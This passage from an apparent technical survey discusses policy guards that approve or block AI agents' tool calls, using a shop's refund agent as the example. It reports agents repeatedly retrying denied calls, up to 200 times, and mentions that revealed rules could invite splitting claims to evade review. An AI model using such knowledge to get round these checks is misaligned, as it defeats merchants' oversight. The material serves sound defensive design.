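The recovery rate varies a lot. In *Sapien*, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks, but only 31% of denied calls on AgentDojo were followed by an allowed one. With these rates, the formula gives a loss of about 3% of tasks on Toolathlon and 13% on AgentDojo. The rates include some justified denials, so these losses are only illustrative. *Sapien* attributes the low rate on AgentDojo to blocks on actions with no alternative, such as a payment the user had requested. A shop's agent similarly has no alternative when a refund is blocked.

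Real errors also aren't independent. Aegis's six false alarms had one cause, and the baggage gate was wrong almost every time it acted. When one faulty rule causes most of the errors, the errors affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but retrying those tasks won't help. Correcting a single rule may remove most of the shop's wrongful denials.

Adding a judge to rules can reduce missed threats without increasing false alarms. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested rules on 630 actions, then added a judge whose verdict counted only when its confidence was high. Missed threats fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, and false alarms stayed at 2.1%.

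### Retries and explanations

In *LEANGUARD*, agents repeated the same call and were denied again after 30% of denials without an explanation, compared with 22% of denials with one. In *Sapien*, some agents kept trying to use a tool missing from their tool list until they reached a limit of 200 retries. Each new attempt after a block took 4.4 to 10.7 seconds on average, far longer than the check itself.

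Explaining a denial cannot help if the check is wrong. *TACT-Bench* (2026) describes a model-based guard that blocked a legitimate refund three times because it found no proof that a review of the claim was complete. The agent had reread the order, and the guard had recorded that the refund was pre-approved. The agent eventually transferred the customer to a human. The shop could automate that transfer after two denials of the same action, but sending every doubtful tool call to a person would bring back the approval fatigue described earlier.

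Good explanations include what the agent can do next. When FORGE blocks an email because of untrusted text and private data, Palumbo and colleagues have it return the reason and advise against emailing outside addresses. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that also names the data the agent should use to build the corrected call. If an agent tries to send a refund to the wrong account, the shop could return "use the account that paid for this order".

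Explanations can also reveal too much, since the model may repeat them to a customer. For example, an explanation that order 5120 belongs to Ben could reach Ana. PayPal's gateway avoids this kind of leak by giving the same "not found or not available" answer whether a model does not exist or the caller is not allowed to use it, and it logs the real reason for staff. *Sapien*, by contrast, returns the source code of the failed condition to the agent.

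How much secrecy matters depends on the rule. Knowing that refunds must go to the original payment account does not help a thief who lacks access to that account. Knowing that a supervisor reviews refunds above 100 dollars might encourage splitting a large claim into smaller ones, so that rule also needs a budget for total refunds. The shop can safely explain how to correct an honest mistake without disclosing other customers' data or the exact patterns it uses to detect fraud.

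### When the policy service is down

If the PDP does not respond, the system can fail closed, which stops the agent's work, or fail open, which removes the protection. A PDP that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and a fail-closed system would issue no refunds during that time. Reddy and colleagues let a call run if a gate crashed, which kept software errors from affecting their measurements of task success but would be a poor default for payments.

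Failing closed also turns small software faults into refusals. In *LEANGUARD*, 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls were stopped because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices. A shop should report such errors to its developers separately, because neither the model nor the customer can correct them.

Sasidharan and colleagues chose a response for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Response of PayPal's gateway |
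|---|---|
| The service that controls access is down | Reject the request |
| An access rule produces an error | Deny the request |
| A spending rule produces an error | Deny the request, or only log the error if the rule is on trial |
| The policy is invalid at startup | Refuse to start |
| A policy update fails to load | Keep the last working version |
| The service that collects statistics is down | Let traffic continue |

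Keeping the last working version of a policy prevents a bad update from stopping all work. But if the update was meant to remove someone's access, that person keeps it until the update loads. The shop could stop issuing refunds when its stored policy exceeds a maximum age. During an outage, it could also queue refunds and rerun every check before releasing them. A customer can usually wait an hour for a 40-dollar refund, but a request to stop a delivery may be too urgent to hold.

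PayPal reports 99.999% availability, by its own business measure, for a gateway that serves more than 12,000 developers and handles millions of requests a day. This is good evidence that a central, fail-closed checkpoint can be reliable at large scale. But few companies have PayPal's staff or several data centres to fall back on.

### Central rules and local copies

A central gateway lets the merchant change a rule once for every agent, but it also concentrates risk. Sasidharan and colleagues describe their gateway as a high-value target because it manages credentials for every model provider. Local rules avoid concentrating risk and adding network delay, but different copies may become inconsistent.

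PayPal combines the two. Staff manage the policy centrally, and each copy of the gateway downloads a numbered version and applies it locally. Business unit administrators can set limits for their own people, but cannot exceed limits that the central administrators have locked. When a change needs approval, the person who requested it cannot approve it. The shop could similarly lock the ban on changing the payout account and let the support manager adjust the refund limit within a fixed range.

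Well-chosen rules also need fewer edits. PayPal's restrictions name the leader of an organisation instead of listing its teams, so a team that moves to another leader automatically comes under that leader's rules. A refund rule that looks up the order's payment account works for every new customer, whereas a list of permitted accounts needs constant updating. Rules can still need retesting when the model changes. Reddy and colleagues found that on three tasks, gates they had selected with GPT-4o mini probably made GPT-5.2 do worse.

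Comparing two sets of rules will not reveal a mistake they share. In a study by Yu and colleagues, automatically written airline rules wrongly refused some cabin upgrades for basic-economy tickets. The hand-written rules contained the same misreading, so the two sets matched on every refusal. The researchers found the errors only when a separate model compared the refused calls with the full text of the policy.
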